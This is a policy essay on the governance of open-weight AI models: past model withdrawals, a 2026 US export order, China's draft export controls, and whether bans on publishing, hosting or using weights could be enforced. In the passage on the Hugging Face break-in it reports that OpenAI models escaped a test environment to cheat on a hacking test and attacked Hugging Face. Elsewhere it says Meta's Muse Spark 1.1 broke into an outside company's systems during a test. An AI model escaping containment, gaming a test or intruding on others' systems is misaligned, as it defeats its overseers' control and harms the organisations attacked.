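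In an earlier case, the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Users spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, congratulated Cursor in a statement quoted by Willison and said that the company had used the model through Fireworks under an authorised partnership. Outsiders can detect an undisclosed base model in a popular product, but enforcement depends on the model's developer, which may prefer a prominent customer to a dispute.

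### Whether users move to newer versions

A closed developer can force users off a model by shutting it down. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes how Anthropic shut down every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. After the shutdown date, every request to a retired model fails.

Users of open-weight models can keep using an older version after a newer one is released, and many do. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to companies that host open-weight models and found that people were still using DeepSeek's V3 and R1 after the newer V3.1 and V3.2 had come out. A likely reason is that a business has already tested the old version and adjusted its instructions to suit it, and would have to repeat that work to switch. The data are a single snapshot of hosted traffic, so they do not show how quickly users switch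 or what people run on their own machines.

Old versions of open-weight models are worth keeping because researchers can rerun them years later to repeat an experiment. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* found that, of 20,575 research papers that used closed models from major providers, 34% relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. Nobody outside the provider can repeat those experiments exactly.

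Moving to a newer version doesn't always improve safety. GLM-5.3, for example, wrote exploits as readily as GLM-5.2. When a new version does have better safeguards, hosts can pass them on to most ordinary users by switching to it. Switching from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro should be fairly easy, since *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as a further-trained version of K3. Its weights came out 100 days after K3's, but it is unknown how many hosts have switched.

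Someone who wants a model without safeguards can choose among all the versions ever released. Suppose Z.ai filtered dangerous virology out of the training data for its next base model. GLM-5.3 would still be available, with whatever it knows about the subject. An attacker would lose only the extra help that an unfiltered version of the new model could have given. If the new model were only slightly better than GLM-5.3, that loss would be almost nothing. Filtering would matter more as later filtered models pulled further ahead in general ability, provided that no other developer released an unfiltered model of the same quality. A developer that starts filtering only once its models are clearly dangerous will already have released a dangerous model that it cannot take back.

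## What happened when models were withheld, withdrawn or restricted

Developers and governments have tried several times to stop a model from spreading or to withdraw one. How long these attempts worked depended mostly on whether anyone else already had the weights or could soon build a similar model.

### Three early attempts

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights and the collection of web pages used to train it, though it described in its paper how it had made both. Working from that description, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt the collection, trained a model of the same size for about $50,000 of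 computing, and published it in August. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

OpenAI's own weights stayed private for almost nine months, but a comparable model was public after six. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained his own version by June, but talking to OpenAI persuaded him not to publish it. His decision changed little, because Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs two months later. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

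In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, using BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't stop people from sending them to each other. Within another week or so, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

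Sharing weights with many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 20 recipients, it is 2%. A small group of testers, such as the security partners to whom Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3, is therefore less likely to leak the weights.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and the Apache 2.0 licence allowed them to share their copies. They soon put the model back on Hugging Face, and hosting companies went on offering the largest version long afterwards. The withdrawal therefore had almost no effect on who could get the model.

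### The June 2026 order and GLM-5.2

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It could do this immediately because nobody outside its control had the weights.

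Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser give the date as 13 June, perhaps because Z.ai was already promoting the model by then. Z.ai advertised it as a model that any company in any country could download and run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention a Qwen-based model from Rio de Janeiro's city government and a model from the Japanese company Sakana, which promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They think none of this was a coincidence.

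Z.ai cannot have trained a large model in four days, so GLM-5.2 would almost certainly have come out that summer anyway. The order may have brought the release forward a little, and it gave Z.ai a good sales pitch.

The US government lifted the controls, and Anthropic's models came back on 1 July, after 19 days. Some people expected customers to move to GLM-5.2 in the meantime. Saif Khan, quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), thought much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". These expectations are not evidence that anyone switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. An order that lasted less than three weeks cannot be the main cause of such a long rise.

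GLM-5.2 wasn't the closest substitute for many users either. The order covered only two models, so a company that lost Fable could switch to Anthropic's Opus or an OpenAI model without changing much else. GLM-5.2 also seems weaker than the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, since it got less than half as far as they did in the British and American institutes' simulated attack on a company network. It may be stronger at finding flaws, and RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) describes it as almost as good as Mythos at that.

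Hosting companies' records could answer the question much better. If people replaced Fable with GLM-5.2, the customers who had used Fable most should have started using GLM-5.2 heavily after 16 June, and some should have returned to Fable after 1 July. Records from the four days between the order and the release would show which models they used before GLM-5.2 was available. If use of GLM-5.2 rose just as much among customers who had never used Fable, that would suggest people simply liked the new model.

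The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of substitution, though it involves safeguards instead of a government order. The company analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2 after closed models refused. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment to cheat on a hacking test. With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would usually take days. Its second reason for using an open model was that its sensitive data could stay on its own machines.

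The June order may have affected governments for longer than it affected customers. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes this step as mirroring the American one. FDD also reports that Chinese officials were growing worried about the hacking abilities of their own country's models, so they might have begun those discussions without an American example.

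### Kimi K3: threats before the weights came out

Moonshot was the first to restrict access to Kimi K3. It launched the model on 16 July 2026 only as a service and announced that the weights would follow on 27 July. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, reports in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) that within a day K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for building websites. Moonshot, however, said that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models.

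Moonshot therefore had eleven days in which it could still cancel the release, and outsiders had time to react. The British and American institutes published their first assessment of K3's hacking abilities on 23 July. At about the same time, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Exporters need a licence to send certain American goods to the foreign organisations on the Entity List. Uren thought on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to it. He also cites a claim by an Axios source that leading US laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

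Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. The threats did not delay them by a single day.

Carrying out the threat earlier would probably not have done much more. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, under its old name Zhipu, and has published every model from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3 since then. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy chips and may deter American partners, but it doesn't stop the company from uploading a model's weights or anyone else from downloading them.

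### What Washington has done since

Since July, the US government has acted mainly on government purchases, chips and access to American models, which it does control. Three agencies issued their warning about distillation in September. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. They add that the order leaves unclear whether it covers models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs. An official might be unable to buy DeepSeek's model but still be able to buy an American product made from it.

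CNAS reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. None of these measures bars Americans from downloading K3.

Restrictions could delay the next generation of models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to new rules on data centres and to OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may slip to 2027, and that Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could double.

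If these reports are right, closed developers have found a way to affect open-weight models before release without the consent of their developers. But this would only delay the models. It wouldn't make GLM-5.5 safer, and a developer short of computing power might spend even less of it on safety training. The reports also appeared only ten days after the Commerce Department's rule, so they are mostly forecasts, and nobody can yet separate the effect of the rule from that of the blocks on distillation.

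Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, so the gap would reach nine months only if nobody released a better open-weight model before about June 2027. That would require several Chinese companies to be stalled at once, and American ones such as Amazon not to overtake them. A nine-month gap would help defenders a lot if they used the time to repair their software.

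### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government can stop Moonshot and Z.ai before they publish a model, which Washington cannot do. It began to consider this publicly during the summer. The commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether and how they could prevent foreigners from downloading model weights, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026). CNAS writes that the options went as far as barring public release.

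On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but immediately required companies to register before exporting anything on the list, including exports already under way. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

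The numerical limits for large models come from Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the catalogue sets three limits: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Separate rules would ban exporting models trained on what China classifies as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" whatever their size.

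For a restricted model, what matters is whether the technology itself leaves China. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), which reproduces answers from the commerce ministry's spokesperson, sets out how the ministry would treat each route to foreign users:

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
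| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installed on other servers abroad | Export, needs a licence |
| From newly published weights | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| From weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

The result is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. A Chinese company would need a licence to install its model on one foreign bank's servers, but would get one automatically if it released the same model publicly. The spokesperson's phrase for the second case means roughly that companies can export as soon as they report. The ministry doesn't try to control weights that are already public, which is sensible because it couldn't enforce controls abroad.

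The draft makes more sense as a way to protect Chinese technology and to let officials learn what is leaving the country. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the draft was overblown because of the automatic approvals. Some people they trust on the subject think the draft has more to do with preventing sales of Chinese start-ups to Western companies, such as the sale of Manus, than with leading models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS took the draft more seriously and saw it as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

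Both readings fit the text, since an approval that is automatic today may not stay automatic. Once developers are used to asking for approval, the ministry could tighten the conditions without setting up a new system. Straits Times columnist Catherine Thorbecke made much the same point in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), writing that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was "making clear that it can".

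The draft could matter most for safety in its rules on hacking technology. The 14 technologies that China would ban from export include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and the 26 it would restrict include AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. If those entries cover only specialised tools, they would not affect the main open-weight models. If officials read them to include any general model that is good at such work, they could apply to the successors of GLM-5.3, which writes exploits on request. The ministry says it is worried that attackers could use the technology against critical infrastructure, and a general model could also help them do that.

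### Open releases since October

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days of the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that both had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", though neither company immediately confirmed it. The registrations show that the authorities expect companies to register the publication of weights, and that they can process a registration in less than a week. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a closed market.

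According to MOFCOM, the main items a company has to register are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. An open release has no particular recipient and usually no price. The main items do not include safety test results, so a developer could complete registration without anyone asking how its model behaves after harmful fine-tuning.

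Chinese developers have kept publishing open models. Brand and Lambert list DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 among October's open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more telling case because Beijing proposes to restrict models of its size. Moonshot built it on K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the draft's limit of 2 trillion. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft, while the consultation was still open. People's Daily Online, which is run by the Communist Party, praised the release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), calling the model the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters.

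Moonshot's registration was less publicized than DeepSeek's and MiniMax's, so it is uncertain whether officials looked at K3.1 Pro before its release, but they did not stop it. The draft has not noticeably reduced the supply of open weights so far, and the delays that Chinese companies expect for 2027 have been blamed on Washington.

### Reaching a developer before release

The US government shut off Fable in one evening but had no way to delay K3. The main difference is that Anthropic is an American company that runs its models as a service, so an order to the company reached every user. Moonshot is in Beijing and was going to publish K3's weights on 27 July, after which it would no longer control them. The government could have applied the same order to an American company that was about to publish weights, but only before the upload. After that, downloaded copies would have stayed in circulation,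 as they did when Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government certainly can prevent releases like those of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, and infers that it did not regard these models as an unacceptable risk. Officials may also not have made up their minds, as he thinks is true of the wider policy. Ten days before K3's weights came out, Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for both open-source AI and better safeguards against losing control of AI.

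China gains a good deal from open releases. Foreign companies build Chinese models into their work, start-ups attract investors and staff, and others run the models for users whom Chinese companies lack the chips to serve. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end these releases, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks it entirely possible that the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests will eventually end them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a three-level system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

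A halt to Chinese releases would have a real but limited effect on which models people can download. Without any Chinese models, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than K3.1 Pro. This estimate is rough, because many American open models start from Chinese ones and might have been worse without them. A ban on new releases would also leave GLM-5.3 and K3 available.

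Instead of blocking a model before release, a government could also make the automatic licence depend on a test under harmful fine-tuning, or on evidence that the developer had filtered dangerous virology out of the training data. Such a condition would also protect against misuse of derivatives and models whose refusal training had been removed, at least where the safeguard was a lack of dangerous knowledge rather than training to refuse. China already requires security assessments for public services, and companies had filed more than 700 large models under them by the end of 2025, Graylin and Rosenwasser report. The process has not kept Chinese developers from releasing models quickly.

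The draft contains no such condition. Anthropic and OpenAI have little standing to ask Beijing for one, though the US government has slightly more. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. If an open-weight model ever causes serious damage in both countries, the two governments would probably first use that channel to discuss what developers should have to show before they publish the next one.

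## Whether a ban on open-weight release could be enforced

A leading developer that can't persuade its rivals to adopt safeguards can ask a government to ban the publication of weights, or to impose a narrower rule, such as safety tests before release. Its influence then depends on what the government can enforce. US officials can fairly easily stop American companies from offering or using a particular model, but they have much less control over foreign developers and private copies.

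### What Anthropic and others have asked for

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

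Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US has and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that only China's army can use. His second worry is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this worse, because nobody can recall them and their use is very hard to monitor. But he argues that a ban on business use would not help, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

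Anthropic asked for three other measures. It wants the US to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to deter industrial-scale distillation. It also wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei wrote that the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because preventing biological weapons is in its interest too. He also called GRAM a promising way to make open weights safer. A developer whose model failed a virology test might, for example, delete the virology module and try again.

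Three days earlier, 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, had signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI soon joined them, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations had signed by 30 July.

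The signers concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that its developer missed.

Amodei and the signers both oppose a general ban, and both want targeted action against companies that unlawfully extract another company's model. They disagree about whether openness favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, particularly in biology, where an attacker might need only widely available materials while a defence takes years to deploy. The signers can point to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in, but that case involved hacking, and they offer no similar one for biology. There are commercial interests on both sides. Nvidia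 sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### Whether mandatory testing is a ban in disguise

Techdirt (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while asking the US to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It says mandatory testing can become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. It also argues that if tests catch dangerous capabilities whatever their source, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

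The first objection depends on where the government sets the threshold for testing. Amodei praises industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. A company that can pay to train a model like Kimi K3 can probably also pay for the tests. The second objection assumes that every developer takes the tests. A US law cannot make Moonshot take them in Beijing, but Anthropic can close Moonshot's accounts without anyone's consent.

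Techdirt's complaint is stronger if the test includes harmful fine-tuning, as it should if the aim is to measure what people could do with public weights. A closed model with strong filters could then pass because its developer decides who may fine-tune it, while an open model with the same abilities could fail. The rule would apply to everyone but stop only the most capable open releases. That may be the right outcome if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but Anthropic's supporters can hardly tell open-weight developers that the rule would treat them the same as everyone else.

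David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports this charge and says both companies are warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Their requests differ, however. OpenAI signed the July letter, has its own open-weight model, and asks for a national framework without explaining how it would work. In Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed a safety bill that did not include the independent tests every six months that Anthropic had supported.

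MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, goes further than Anthropic in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), arguing that a mandatory review is ineffective unless the government bans models that fail it. Amodei doesn't say in his post what should happen to such a model. The US government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which MacCarthy finds hard to justify. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a test, and in August Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. If version 1.1 needed testing, version 1.2 surely does too, since Meta could not withdraw the weights after publishing them.

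### Four different bans

People who argue about a ban on open weights often have different bans in mind. A government could forbid developers to publish weights, others to host or distribute them, businesses to use them, or anyone to possess them.

| Forbidden act | Whom the ban reaches | Evidence that enforcement needs | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Developers based in the country | The upload, which is public | Foreign developers, thieves, anonymous uploaders |
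| Hosting or distributing | Model hubs, cloud companies, services that run models | A match between a file or service and the banned model | Foreign hosts, direct file-sharing, private copies |
| Business use | Companies that keep records and answer to regulators | Internal records or testimony from staff | Criminals, private individuals, undisclosed derivatives |
| Possession | In principle, everyone in the country | A search of private machines | Nearly anyone who keeps quiet about it |

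The US could easily enforce a ban on open-weight releases by its own companies, since a company like Amazon could not have released a model like Ergo in secret. But the leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, so the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier that day would have been the same under a US ban. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would steer governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. A US ban would be much more effective if China also had one.

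Hubs can recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a compressed or fine-tuned copy would get past this check. To catch such a copy, the hub would have to compare the weights themselves or test the model for traces of its parent. Many uploaders now name the parent model in a tag, which makes derivatives easy to identify. A ban would give them a reason to stop, and researchers who rely on those tags to trace derivatives would lose some of their best data.

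A ban on business use would run into a different problem, because a company can use an open-weight model without leaving any payments, contracts or shipments for an investigator to trace. Two House committees encountered this problem in 2026, in a seven-month examination of how American companies use Chinese models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US providers' machines, and one of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

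The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party learned about US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models by asking the companies for documents and briefings. This works for a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it would be slow across a whole economy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, whose buyers may never learn where it came from. The committees' joint report does not call for a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials", which would record the models inside a product, among the report's 12 recommendations. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

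Any such rule must define when a modified model still counts as Chinese. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, or derivatives of those models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) explains that the draft covers models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A compressed Qwen model clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether an American model qualifies if 1% of its training data came from Qwen's answers, and an inspector probably couldn't detect that data from the weights. The Defense Department can require suppliers who want its money to disclose such data.

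A ban on possession would be by far the hardest to enforce, because K3 has many legitimate uses and a renamed copy on an encrypted disk looks like any other large file. MacCarthy points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. Images of abuse, however, have no legitimate use for ordinary people, and investigators can recognise known ones by their hashes. A ban on possessing K3 would mainly give prosecutors an extra charge against people they had already caught doing something else. It would also affect researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

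### Is a ban impossible?

The usual objection to a ban is that it cannot work once weights are public. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, replied that a government can keep companies from hosting or using a model even if it can't delete every copy.

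Mollick is right about companies. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the US. The department did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had, and it didn't need to, because the software soon became much less useful without updates. American shops and business customers had little reason to defy the order, and they would have just as little reason to defy a ban on Kimi.

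The comparison also partly supports Peng. K3 needs no updates from Moonshot, so a copy downloaded before a ban would work just as well years later. And the people who most worry Amodei are not businesses choosing a supplier.

Suppose that 90% of K3's ordinary users rely on American hosts, but only 40% of would-be attackers do. A perfectly enforced hosting ban would cut off all of these users, but if half of the attackers among them then found a foreign host, the ban would stop only 20% of all would-be attackers. Nobody has measured the real shares, but reliance on American hosts is very likely higher among ordinary users than among attackers. A ban can therefore succeed as a trade measure and still do little against deliberate misuse.

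### Why size makes hosts a control point

The largest open-weight models need hardware that very few people own. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve are needed just to hold the weights. The chips also need fast connections between them and some spare memory for the text the model is processing.

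Most users depend on a company to host the model for them. K3 had seven hosts on OpenRouter the day its weights came out, few enough for a regulator to write to all of them in an afternoon. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. They can see when an account sends thousands of requests about breaking into the same network, and they can close the account. A government could require this kind of monitoring without banning the model, which would hinder careless attackers without disrupting legitimate uses such as Airbnb's customer service.

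A ban is harder to enforce when the host only rents out machines. Fireworks knows it is serving K3 because it sells that service, but a cloud company that rents out twelve chips may not know what the customer is running on them, and many of its business customers would object if it looked. An attacker with some technical skill could rent the chips for a weekend, load the weights and delete everything afterwards. To close this gap, a government would have to make cloud companies identify their customers or inspect large jobs, which would affect far more people than Kimi's users.

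Compression also weakens the control point. Storing each of K3's weights in 2 bits would reduce the model to about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight H200s. K3 has less to gain from compression than many other models, because its published files already use only about 4.5 bits per weight, and cutting further would probably make its answers worse. But smaller models keep improving. Beam, which the US start-up Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight it would take up about 250 gigabytes, so two H200s could hold it. Once a model of that size can do what K3 does now, a hosting rule will miss many more of the people who want that ability.

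Hosts can also be abroad. If American companies stopped offering K3, their customers could send requests to a company in another country or to Moonshot itself. The US could forbid its businesses to use these foreign hosts, and most would obey. An individual with a foreign payment card and software that hides their location would be harder to stop, though they would be trusting an unfamiliar company with a record of their requests.

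The US government has some influence over foreign hosts through the chips they need. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The first requirement depends on who the data centre's customers are, so a Brazilian company running K3 for Brazilian customers would not trigger it merely by choosing a Chinese model.

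### What US law allows

The Commerce Department used export law to shut down Fable, but export law is poorly suited to restricting published weights. The regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. K3's weights are available to anyone with an internet connection, so this exemption very probably covers them. US sanctions law similarly exempts existing "informational materials", a category that traditionally includes books and films.

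It is less certain whether the export exception protects a company that has not yet published, because the upload the government would want to stop is also what makes the material public. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as releasing a model's technology, but handing over the weights probably does. An order to stop Amazon from privately sending weights to a foreign company would therefore have a firmer basis than the order against Fable. An order to stop Amazon from publishing them to the world would raise questions about both the exception and free speech.

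In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control, numbered 4E091, on certain closed model weights. Gomes notes that it excluded models whose weights were public, so it would have applied to a stolen copy of Claude but not to Llama. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Congress could pass a new version without the exclusion, but according to Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. An export control would also do little about misuse inside the US.

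The main problem with using export law against Chinese models such as K3 is that it governs what leaves the country, and these models are imports. The ban on Kaspersky software rested on a 2019 executive order about technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review calls this order a poor basis for restricting Anthropic because it was designed for imports. That design makes it much better suited to a Chinese model. The order could probably support a ban on American companies offering K3 as a service, as it did for Kaspersky. A ban on downloading a free file would be harder to defend, because the order's powers come from the sanctions statute, which exempts informational materials.

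Adding Moonshot to the US Commerce Department's Entity List would probably not stop Americans from using its open-weight models. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and people who download a model send the company nothing. Hugging Face, an American company, openly ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 while Z.ai was on the list. SiliconANGLE, however, writes that listing several Chinese laboratories, which the department considered in 2025, would effectively have banned US companies from using their models without a licence.

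Treasury sanctions could have more effect on Moonshot, because they can ban all dealings with a company. They could make it illegal for large hosts to sign the revenue-sharing contract that K3's licence requires. GLM-5.2's hosts need no such contract with Z.ai. Moonshot's licence terms therefore give the US government a way to restrict K3 that it lacks for more permissively licensed models.

A law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court could easily decide that this reasoning doesn't apply to weights, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. But it could also decide that weights are protected, because researchers publish them to share findings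 and a language model's main product is text.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the film was unprotected. A testing law with published thresholds and a short deadline would be more likely to meet these standards than one that let officials hold back any model that worried them. Rules about what the government itself buys raise the fewest free-speech problems, which may be one reason Congress has started there.

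None of this gives Washington authority over a developer in Beijing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, with access to the US market as the incentive. Moonshot hopes to earn money from American cloud companies, so it might agree to tests in return for access. Losing access would matter less to a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing when Americans run them.

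### Duties on people who modify models

If a government can't stop a release, it could regulate the downstream developers who modify the model afterwards. Williams and colleagues expect direct duties on these developers to be hard to apply and possibly stifling, because there are many of them, they are diverse, and their number is growing quickly. They think duties on upstream developers, who build the original models, will be necessary, with direct duties added where a downstream developer could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

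Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, with legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds apply. For the most powerful models, those the EU regards as posing systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

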